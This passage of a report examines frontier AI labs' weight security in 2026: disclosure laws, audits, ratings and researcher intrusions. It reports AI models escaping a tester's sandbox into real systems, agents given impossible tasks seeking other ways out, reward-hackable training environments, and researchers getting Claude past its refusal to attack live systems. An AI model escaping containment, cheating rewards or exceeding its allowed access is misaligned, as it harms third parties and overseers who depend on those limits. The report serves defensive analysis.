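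The effort also counts in Anthropic's favour. Established companies have similar gaps, often older ones, and few would halt most product work to close them. Microsoft did so in early 2002, when it stopped developing Windows for about two months while some 8,500 people looked for security flaws. Its Security Development Lifecycle grew out of that work. The comparison suggests that Anthropic in 2026 was roughly where Microsoft was in 2002, skilled and well funded but only beginning to make security a condition of shipping products.

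#### The training-environment freeze

In the same month, Anthropic stopped all changes to the reinforcement learning environments for its production models. Its teams had been creating environments faster than its review system could check them. Some training runs had also accidentally used a model's private reasoning as training material, which Anthropic tries hard to avoid because it could teach a model to hide that reasoning. The company traced the mistake to several misconfigurations and found other problems that had built up in messy code.

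The freeze lasted about a month. Engineers rebuilt the system so that every environment and reward had to follow an agreed specification, and environment owners used the pause to test and repair their environments. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of its production environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating. Each one had to pass a new review before it could return to training.

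This is ordinary change control, introduced late and all at once. Automated monitors correctly flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use. Anthropic has since been tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

#### What the effort missed

Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in the spring work, especially those that outside companies run on its behalf. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. When its models broke into real systems from an outside tester's environment in 2026, the company found that it had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the configuration of that environment.

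Anthropic then paused cyber evaluations and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen. Outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards must now run them in sandboxes that have no internet access by default, check this before every evaluation, and keep the keys to the model outside the sandbox. Anthropic also asks them to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision, and to confirm that each exercise can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways out.

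### What the law now compels

Until 2026, developers disclosed almost everything in these documents voluntarily. California and the European Union now require them to disclose some information about their security, though much of what the EU requires goes only to the regulator. New York will also require disclosure from January 2027.

| Law | Start date | What it requires on security | Deadline for reporting an incident |
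|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A published framework that covers how the developer secures its unreleased weights | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A published framework much like California's | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Adequate security for the model and its physical infrastructure | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, under the Code |

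#### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that includes their approach to securing "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The phrase covers theft and sabotage, including by insiders, but does not distinguish between basic and sophisticated insiders.

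SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection. A developer could meet this clause with a short description of modest security, as long as it follows that description. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A security claim that was only public relations in 2024 can now create legal risk, so it is somewhat better evidence of the developer's actual practices.

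Under SB 53, companies may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document and says its risk reports may meet some regulatory requirements but are not meant to cover them all.

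Under California's reporting duty, unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft, counts as its own category of critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a spy copied a frontier model and used it quietly, the developer would probably have no duty under this clause to tell the state.

#### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It required large developers to describe cybersecurity protections against unauthorized access that could lead to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". That phrase would have made it awkward for a company to leave states and skilled insiders out of its public description.

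Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and amendments in 2026 replaced much of the text with language close to California's. The main addition for security is that developers must report an incident within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days California allows. The law also creates a dedicated New York office to oversee the companies. Developers don't have to comply until January 2027, so the law can't explain any disclosure made so far.

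#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU has the strongest substantive requirements. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can show that it complies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

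Signatories must define a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". An appendix lists measures such as encryption, independent security reviews, background checks for people who could obtain access to model weights, and a register of every device and location that stores the weights. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

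ASL-3 alone seems unlikely to satisfy this, because it leaves out the insiders with the most access. Anthropic may well set a broader goal in its EU submissions, but outsiders can't easily find out. Under the Code, developers send the full documents to the European Commission's AI Office and are expected to publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

The Code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is sensible, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one anyone can download. But each strong open-weight release can therefore reduce the number of closed models that the Code's security rules cover.

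### What self-reports cannot show

The biggest gap in these disclosures is how widely each control is applied. Anthropic listed the same ten controls in February, April and August 2026, although it rebuilt a good part of its defences in between, in the largest security effort in its history. Readers therefore can't learn much from the list about how secure the company is. They would also need to know how many accounts have standing access, how many exceptions are open, and what share of machines each control covers.

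A company also can't disclose what it hasn't noticed. Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar case, and only then found that its own models had broken into outside systems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, thezvi uses this against Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal a seriously misbehaving model. The models had repeatedly had unintended internet access, and nobody noticed until that search. The same doubt applies to intruders, since a company's statement that it has found no theft is reassuring only to the extent that the company could detect one.

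The reports also go out of date quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's August report, published on the 14th, covers events only up to 15 July. The company disclosed its first three break-ins two weeks after that cut-off. A month's delay, though it would be short for a bank's annual report, is long for a lab that may deploy a new model internally in the meantime.

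People inside Anthropic can check some of what the public can't. The company shares the full roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. It also promised to show the redacted parts of its April update to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets rules for external review, and since April the Trust has been able to request one. According to thezvi, the Trust did not request a review of the August report.

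Companies that disclose more about their security give outsiders more to criticise. Anthropic's reports contain failed monitors, redacted caveats and postponed goals, which a critic can list at length, as this section has. xAI's single claim about stopping non-state thieves offers almost nothing to criticise. rud.is describes the accounts of incidents as the most useful part of Anthropic's report because they are specific enough for someone to prove them wrong. If readers punish companies for publishing such details, companies have good reason to publish fewer of them, unless somebody with access to the systems can also check the companies that disclose little.

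## Audits, certificates and outside ratings

Auditors hired by a lab can see more of its security than any other outsider, but the lab decides which systems they examine. Independent raters choose their own questions but must answer them mostly from published documents. No public security assessment of a frontier lab has yet given the assessor both deep access and the freedom to examine any system, so readers can learn little from a result unless they know what the assessor could see.

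### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

American business customers usually ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. The company describes its system and lists its controls, and an accounting firm audits them against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add other topics such as confidentiality or availability. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report is much more useful because it covers whether those controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

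Auditors test many controls by sampling. Suppose a lab requires a manager to approve every new access right. The auditor takes the list of rights granted during the year, picks perhaps 25 and asks to see the approvals. If 5 percent of the year's grants lacked approval, the sample has a 28 percent chance of missing all of them (0.95²⁵). If 2 percent lacked approval, the chance is 60 percent. Sampling is fairly good at finding repeated failures but poor at finding a single one, such as a forgotten copy of a model. An auditor who finds missing approvals lists them as exceptions, and can still give a clean opinion if other controls make up for them.

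ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company has to assess its risks, choose controls to address them and keep checking that the process works. The current version lists 93 controls, and the company may leave out any it can justify as unnecessary. A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between. The certificate is decent evidence that the company is managing risk, but it doesn't show how much risk the company has accepted.

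OpenAI and Anthropic advertise both a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate for their APIs and business products. Google and Microsoft hold both for the clouds through which they sell models. The French lab Mistral also holds both.

#### Why a clean report may not cover the weights

The company sets the scope of both audits, normally with its customers in mind. A SOC 2 auditor judges the controls against the company's commitments to customers, which mostly concern customer data and the availability of the service. If a thief copies only the model weights, the company may not have broken any of those commitments. The company also has little commercial reason to pay for an audit of a research cluster that customers never use.

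The report may also leave out suppliers. Under the "carve-out" method, the auditor excludes the cloud provider's controls and refers readers to the provider's own report. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating the provider's audit for every customer, but both audits can then miss the boundary between the lab and its cloud provider, where some of the hardest questions about model weights arise.

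The certificates still provide some evidence that the weights are protected. The inference servers behind an API hold a copy of the model and are probably within the audit's scope, and company-wide controls such as hardware login keys protect the research cluster too. Customers can usually get the full SOC 2 report by signing a confidentiality agreement. It helps to read the system description before the auditor's opinion, to check whether it includes the checkpoint store and the training cluster.

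OpenAI said in its June 2024 post on research infrastructure that it was exploring compliance schemes for its research environment. It said any such scheme would need some customization because protecting model weights is a special problem.

Government certificates have the same limitation. US agencies can use Claude and OpenAI's models through Amazon and Microsoft cloud regions with FedRAMP High authorization, which is the outside standard RAND attaches to SL4. Fairly strict controls that outsiders have checked therefore protect those copies of the weights. But the authorization does not cover the lab's own research cluster, and a thief would presumably rather steal the copy there.

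### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to an account of the story, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not independently verify the story.

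Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the White House National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect their models, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more and should be required to. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) adds that Rosen thinks stronger security would require isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow research. She also wants the US government to give labs classified threat assessments and specialist help.

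Anthropic objected that RAND had conducted the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This objection is the main public evidence of who conducted them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND only with writing the standards.

The objection is a good reason to distrust the fine distinction between "at" and "just below" a level. Outsiders cannot count the accounts with standing access to weights, or find the one cluster that still allows unrestricted outgoing traffic. But Anthropic's own reports support the main conclusion. SL3 covers insiders, and Anthropic does not claim to stop those with the most access, so it has not shown that it is fully at SL3, however little its reviewers saw.

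OpenAI has made no comparable public statement, so its rating depends much more on Rosen and the two anonymous sources. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes gives the date of the reviews. If the reviewers looked at Anthropic before April 2026, their rating predates its spring hardening effort.

The reported warning about states is less informative than the headlines suggest, because even a lab that met SL3 perfectly would still be vulnerable to a capable intelligence service. It is more surprising that two of the world's leading labs may fall short even of SL3, roughly the level at which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place defence contractors.

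### Earlier estimates by experts

By June 2024, researchers at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. The Washington Times (2024) summarised their verdict on some top labs' defences against espionage as "pitiful". The forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, placed an imaginary leading lab at SL2 in early 2026, still working towards SL3. In August 2025, a commentary in War on the Rocks (2025) called America's most advanced AI research "critically vulnerable to theft and sabotage". The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies as a group at roughly SL3.

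Read in order, these estimates seem to show that the industry improved by about one level in two years. There probably has been real improvement. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team recalled that the team had two people in 2022, both part-time. Security has since grown into a sizeable part of the company.

However, the estimates are too different to form a trend. The Gladstone researchers were talking about spies, the scenario's lab was fictional, and the 2026 essay gives one figure for several companies. The experts also probably didn't form their views independently, since they read the same RAND report and many of them know each other. Four people who agree that labs are near SL3 may be relying on one or two original observations.

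Between June 2024 and December 2026, however, none of them thought a leading lab could keep out a state determined to steal its model. Anthropic says the same of itself and every other frontier developer.

### Grades for published safety frameworks

The narrowest of the outside ratings covers only what companies have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A missing topic scores 0 percent, a partly developed one 25, and an exemplary one 100. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

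Anthropic has the highest score, at only 34 percent. OpenAI scores 33, and the median is 18. A company that matched the best existing answer on every criterion would score 54, so much of the shortfall comes from practices that at least one competitor has already documented.

Security falls under "risk treatment", one of the study's four equally weighted dimensions. The dimension includes containment, the study's term for information security controls that prevent a model from being stolen or from copying itself out. It also includes safeguards against misuse, evidence that a model is safe, and continued monitoring, so it is only a rough guide to security:

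| Company | Risk treatment | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 38% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 28% | 18% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 20% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% |
| Amazon | 23% | 18% |
| Meta | 20% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 16% |
| Cohere | 12% | 8% |
| Magic | 8% | 11% |
| Naver | 8% | 10% |
| xAI | 5% | 16% |

(SaferAI helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write its framework, and discloses this.)

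The table scores only whether each company has made a commitment in writing, so it doesn't rank how hard their weights are to steal. The researchers point out that a company with a short document will score badly even if its private controls are strong, and that a detailed document will score well even if the company follows through poorly. A company that promised an outside audit would keep its marks even if it then hired an auditor with too little expertise.

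The study is more useful for showing who inside a company is supposed to check on security and safety. Seven of the 12 frameworks score zero for involving internal audit, which at a bank tests whether staff follow the rules and reports the results to the board. A company may have an internal audit department without mentioning it, but these frameworks are supposed to explain who checks what.

### The AI Safety Index

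The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, draws on more evidence. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute gave them public material dated up to 3 June and the companies' answers to a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey.

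eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where a B is worth 3. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index's six domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. None of them is information security. A company can lose marks for seeking military contracts or gain them for publishing the instructions it gives its models, and neither has much to do with whether a thief could copy the weights. Mistral came last in the index, yet it holds the same security certificates as the companies at the top.

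The institute's recommendations for Google DeepMind and Meta include audits of their safety frameworks. The index credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits, though these cover safety more broadly. Little else in the index would be useful to a security team.

### Whether the ratings agree

Two of these assessments cover enough of the same companies for a direct comparison:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
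|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's overall score, 2025 frameworks | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| AI Safety Index, safety frameworks, evidence to June 2026 | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| AI Safety Index, overall place among nine | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 7th |

The order is almost the same in both ratings, except that Google DeepMind and Meta change places. Their SaferAI scores are only one point apart. The researchers attribute the difference to method, since Meta's document describes threats in more detail and Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, a third rating that also counts published research and other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

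Some of the remaining difference between the ratings comes from when they were done. SaferAI graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute had evidence from after the change. Several companies also published fuller frameworks before the American and European legal deadlines.

The document-based ratings agree reasonably well with each other, as expected when people grade similar documents. It is much harder to test whether they agree with the security estimates. The December reviews put Anthropic and OpenAI at about the same level, which fits their nearly equal framework scores, but two companies are too few to establish a pattern. Google DeepMind would be a more informative case, because its framework score is far below Anthropic's, yet many security engineers would expect Google's infrastructure to be harder to break into. However,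 there is no public estimate of Google DeepMind's own security level.

For a customer or regulator concerned about theft, the December reviews are the best public evidence on the two companies they cover, even though their method is undisclosed. The certificates are the best evidence on the products within their scope. The framework scores and the index should change anyone's estimate of a lab's security only slightly. The exception is a company that has nothing in writing, because an auditor would have no documents to check it against.

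### Counting what mature companies do

Raters have mostly compared labs with each other or with an ideal. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) compares a company's software security practices with those that other companies actually use. It began in 2008, when researchers studied nine firms with well-regarded software security programmes, including Google and Microsoft, and recorded their activities. The fifteenth edition, which the software security company Black Duck published in January 2025, covers 121 firms and more than 120 activities.

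An assessor interviews the people who run software security and marks each activity as present or absent. The model groups the activities into 12 practices, such as code review, training and penetration testing, and sorts the activities by how common they are. In recent editions, nearly nine in ten firms hired outside penetration testers, and about as many had basic host and network security. A company can see from its scorecard that it isn't doing something nearly everyone in its industry does, which managers may find more persuasive than a consultant's opinion.

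No frontier lab seems to have published a scorecard. Based on their disclosures, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably get credit for most of the common activities, including outside testing and a link between developers and the incident response team. In that sense they already resemble mature software companies.

But marking an activity as present or absent has the same weakness as Anthropic's list of ten controls, because it doesn't show how much of a company's infrastructure the activity covers. BSIMM is also about building software, so it is of little use for assessing bandwidth limits, guards or a cloud provider's technicians.

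A version for labs would be easy to design. One team would visit each lab with a list of perhaps 40 activities, such as limiting outgoing data from the checkpoint store, rehearsing a shutdown of the public service, or testing every sandbox for internet access before use. The team would publish only the totals. If four of six labs had rehearsed a shutdown, the other two would learn that they were behind, but an attacker would not learn which two they were. With so few labs, anonymity would be weak, because each lab that announced it performed an activity would make it easier to identify those that didn't. Still, nobody currently knows these totals, probably not even the labs.

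### Audits that go deeper

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that combine a SOC 2 auditor's access with an independent rater's freedom to ask questions. Auditors would examine the whole company and see non-public information, including staff interviews and governance records. The audits would cover four subjects, namely information security, misuse, unintended model behaviour and wider social harms. For each, auditors would verify the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

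They grade audits by how much confidence the result deserves, using four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Considerable reliance on information from the company; conclusions mainly about particular systems | The best current practice; proposed as the baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, a view of the whole organisation | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
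| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

To take an example that is not from the paper, an auditor might test a lab's claim that a second employee approves every request for access to weights. With little access, the auditor reads the policy and a selection of approvals that the lab has chosen. With more access, the auditor matches every read in the checkpoint store's complete access log to an approval, which would also expose automated accounts that need no approval. To rule out deception, the auditor would need proof that the lab had not edited the log or kept a second store. Providing that proof is a hard technical problem, which is why the top of the scale is still a research project.

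The proposal by Brundage and colleagues addresses several weaknesses of existing certificates. Auditors could set their own criteria, so a lab couldn't choose only flattering ones. They would also state the assumptions behind each finding, which would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true. For example, a conclusion about outgoing traffic might expire when the lab adds a new cluster. The proposal also includes reviews after serious incidents and automated monitoring between the main audits, because a report on a fast-growing lab can become misleading within weeks.

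Independence is harder to arrange, since the company usually pays its auditor and can hire a more lenient one the next year. The paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, waiting periods before people move between labs and auditors, and experiments with other ways of paying auditors. It also calls for a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. Several of the people behind the paper work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from a market in audits, though this doesn't weaken the argument for outside verification.

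Labs will object that giving an auditor deep access creates another way in for attackers. The objection has some force, because an auditor's laptop containing a map of the lab's defences would be a valuable target. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Anthropic has already gone further for safety reviews. In October 2026 it gave the evaluator METR employee-level access to its internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). These reviews are not security audits, but they make it difficult to argue that a lab could never give outsiders so much access.

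### How other industries enforce security

Even a better audit achieves little if a company can ignore the result, which is why RAND's study of seven compliance regimes lists enforcement among the foundations of a working regime. The table describes US regimes in three of the sectors RAND studied (nuclear, chemical and health care) and in four others that handle inspection and penalties differently.

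| Sector | Inspection | Penalty | What it suggests for labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Government inspectors work at each plant; mock attackers test the guards at least every three years | Fines; the regulator can order a shutdown | Vetted inspectors can work among secrets every day |
| Chemicals | Government inspectors, with stricter standards for more dangerous sites | Fines or closure, until the law lapsed in July 2023 | Standards can rise with the danger, but a regime can vanish if Congress does not renew it |
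| Health care | Mostly investigations after a breach or complaint | Settlements and fines; the insurer Anthem paid $16 million in 2018 | Inspection after a breach comes too late for stolen weights |
| Electricity | An industry body with federal backing audits major operators about every three years | Fines that can exceed $1 million a day per violation | An industry can write its own standards if a regulator approves and enforces them |
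| Payment cards | Private assessors visit the largest merchants every year | Fines; loss of the right to take cards | Private companies can enforce a standard without a law |
| Defence contracting | Accredited private assessors test many contractors every three years | No certificate, no contract | Assessors already exist for the standard RAND attaches to SL3 |
| Banking | Government examiners work inside the largest banks | Fines and orders; Capital One paid $80 million in 2020 | A regulator can punish poor planning as well as the breach itself |

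The payment card scheme also shows that a company can pass an assessment and still be breached. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013. Two months later, intruders were stealing its customers' card numbers through a connection that belonged to a heating and refrigeration contractor. An honest assessor can miss such a route, and a company can open a new one soon after the assessment.

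For preventing the theft of model weights, the timing of inspections matters more than the size of fines. Fines after a breach work tolerably for patient records, because a hospital that is fined for one breach has reason to prevent the next. But an AI lab may have only one model worth stealing in a given year, so a fine after the theft may come too late. That favours the approach used in the nuclear and defence industries, where someone checks a company's security before it may operate or win a contract.

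Penalties seem to work best when they also take away something the company needs. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, about 1 percent of the cost of a hundred-million-dollar training run, and does not provide for inspectors to check a lab's security. A lab that would have to delay a model by a month to fix its security might reasonably prefer to pay the fine. Losing government customers or insurance cover would be harder to ignore. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing rules and settle how insurance applies to AI risks.

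Labs could borrow from the defence scheme without waiting for any of this. Its assessors test contractors against a version of NIST SP 800-171 that has 110 requirements on subjects such as access, logging and incident response. A lab could ask them to assess its research cluster and checkpoint store, then publish the scope and result. The standard was written to protect sensitive documents, so the assessment would not cover bandwidth limits or confidential computing. But it would give the public its first independent check of the machines that hold the unreleased models, against requirements the lab did not choose.

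## Break-ins by security researchers

Security researchers who break into a lab can test its defences without its help, whereas an auditor mostly depends on what the lab is willing to show. In 2026, researchers got into both OpenAI and Anthropic. Both intrusions began in software from another company, and neither is known to have reached model weights.

### From a help forum to OpenAI's code

On 25 July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security company, took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and used one of those accounts to reach OpenAI's internal code. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini published their account, *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), on 13 September.

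The researchers started with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on another company's software, Discourse. A flaw in one of Discourse's image-processing components gave them control of the forum's server. A weakness in OpenAI's own login system then let them into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in to the forum. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and one employee had connected it to the company's private code repository. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI has not publicly described the login weakness.

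The researchers needed less than 72 hours, with help from Anthropic's Claude. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 found the image flaw but couldn't turn it into a reliable attack. Anthropic then released Opus 5, which did so overnight. *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) points out that people still chose the target and found the login weakness. It adds that the model refused to write attacks on live systems, but the researchers worked around this safeguard.

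The AI cost less than $3,000. In *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, Kanchwala (2026) says this covered the OpenAI break-in alone, while Trent says it covered a longer campaign against the same image component at several companies. The figure excludes the time of three skilled people, which was probably worth more.

To prove their access without reading anything sensitive, the researchers had the employee's Codex open a harmless pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. Then they stopped. They say the accounts could also have led to Slack messages and email. Since a pull request is only a proposal, the test didn't reveal whether OpenAI's reviewers would have caught a malicious one. (This one was number 1,186,742, so it would have had plenty of company.)

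The first of two standard practices that failed was patching. A fix for the image flaw had existed since the previous year, but nobody had labelled it as a security fix, and the forum's version didn't include it. Besides OpenAI, Hacktron traced the same image component to Slack, Meta and GitHub's business product.

The second failure was OpenAI's own, and it was a failure of least privilege. A login at a public forum should not open an employee's account on a coding agent, let alone an agent with access to internal code. Trent likewise argues that a company should keep its community logins separate from its production ones. Repairing the forum alone would not have solved the problem, because any other service that used the same login would have been just as good a starting point.

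OpenAI's response was much better. It confirmed a fix to its side about 14 hours after the first report, on a Saturday. Its detection looks weaker. According to Trent, Hacktron said that only Shopify noticed anything during the whole campaign. If so, OpenAI learned of the intrusion from the researchers who carried it out.

### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

Cathedral is a security startup founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's defunct cost-cutting office. In October 2026 it reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, through flaws in third-party administrative and sales software. The agents reached data including meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relays a Washington Post story. They also reached some customers' contact and account details,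 according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026).

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed limited information in its IT, sales and human resources systems. It said they had not accessed model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the flaws. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security.

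These two accounts agree on most of the facts and differ mainly on how much those facts matter. Anthropic is right that access to salary records is far from access to stored model checkpoints. But the records could help a spy recruit an insider by showing what employees earn and who has been offered a job elsewhere. Meeting transcripts may also contain research ideas. An outsider can't judge how serious the intrusion was without knowing which meeting transcripts the agents reached.

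According to Abdullahi, Anthropic said that Cathedral broke the terms of its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Both could be true, because researchers' customs mostly require them to do no damage and report what they find, whereas a bounty programme also limits which systems they may test and how much data they may open. Autonomous agents make such limits harder to respect, because an agent can open a folder of private messages before any person has decided whether it should.

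Supplier control failed, as did least privilege for the programs suppliers provide. An outside sales tool needs some customer records, but rarely salaries or internal messages. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, told the newspaper that connecting such tools to company systems is already an enormous problem for everyone.

Anthropic said that it detected some of Cathedral's activity before the report arrived and blocked the access that same day. It had extended its monitoring during the spring hardening effort, which may have helped. Network segmentation may also have kept the agents away from the weights, but nobody has said whether the agents tried to reach them.

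### Scanning for leaked keys and open databases

Other researchers search the public internet for systems that companies have left unsecured. They usually don't have to bypass any defences, so their findings are good evidence of how carefully companies handle routine security. The table gives four cases, including one from a company with a very mature security programme.

| Case | What outsiders found | Practice that failed | Practice that held |
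|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI researchers, 2023 | A public link that opened 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers | Least privilege; the link was valid until 2051 | Microsoft cancelled the link within two days |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | A database open to anyone, with more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys | Requiring a login | DeepSeek closed it within about an hour |
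| xAI, spring 2025 | An employee's key on the code-sharing site GitHub, which gave access to at least 60 private models | Replacing a leaked key; it still worked two months after the first warning | The file disappeared within hours once the security team knew |
| 50 leading private AI companies, November 2025 | Confirmed leaks of passwords or keys on GitHub at 65 percent of the companies | Keeping secrets out of code | ElevenLabs and LangChain fixed their leaks promptly |

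Wiz found all of these except the xAI key, which the security company GitGuardian flagged and the journalist Brian Krebs reported. The key let its holder send questions to unreleased models but not access their weights.

Wiz searched the current code of the 50 companies on a *Forbes* list, along with old versions of files and employees' personal projects. Wiz didn't name most of the companies, so the study doesn't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic had leaked anything. (Sixty-five percent of 50 is 32.5, so Wiz either rounded the figure or left some companies out.) One company leaked secrets even though it had no public code and only 14 members on GitHub. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either never reached the company or got no reply.

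That silence is probably more worrying than the leaks, because a mature company has somebody whose job is to read such warnings. Programmers everywhere put keys in code by mistake. GitGuardian counted nearly 24 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2024 and found that 70 percent of those leaked in 2022 still worked. In a 2023 scan, Lasso Security found 1,681 working keys for the model-sharing site Hugging Face, some of which opened accounts belonging to Google, Meta and Microsoft. Nobody seems to have run Wiz's search on companies in another industry, such as banks, so we can't tell from the 65 percent figure whether AI companies are more careless than others.

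The Microsoft link also let visitors change and delete files, which made the mistake a supply-chain risk as well as a leak. An attacker could have planted malicious code in the AI models stored there, which other people were downloading.

### What a test can prove

A successful break-in proves that a route was open, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that no route exists. Suppose a lab's security chief is 90 percent sure that some route to the weights exists, and that a testing team has a 30 percent chance of finding a route if there is one (both figures are invented). If the team finds nothing, she should still be 86 percent sure. If five equally good teams work independently and all find nothing, she should be 60 percent sure.

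Outsiders rarely hear about failed break-in attempts. Hacktron had been studying frontier AI companies for a few months before it published its successful break-in at OpenAI. If it tried equally hard at another lab and failed, that lab may deserve some credit for its security, but readers wouldn't know about the attempt. Two published break-ins therefore don't show that OpenAI and Anthropic are less secure than Google DeepMind or Meta.

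A lab can estimate how many flaws it has by hiring two teams and comparing their lists. If one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists, the second team found half of what the first did. That suggests it finds about half of all the flaws, so there are probably around 20, of which the teams have found 16. This method comes from counting wild animals, and software engineers have borrowed it for inspections. It tends to underestimate the total, because both teams find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

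Hacktron's researchers gained access at OpenAI that would have let an attacker read internal code and propose changes to it. To steal model weights, the attacker would still have had to reach a machine that holds them and move terabytes out of the network. The access approvals and traffic limits that OpenAI described in 2024 should have blocked someone with only one employee's Codex account. Hacktron stopped before reaching those controls, so its break-in doesn't show whether they would have worked.

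Anthropic's statement that the weights were untouched needs the same care. It describes what Cathedral's agents did in less than 12 hours, not what a patient intruder could have done with the same access. Only a test that starts inside the business systems and tries to reach the weights could show that. RAND asks for such attempts at SL4, and a lab could publish how many it made and how far each one got.

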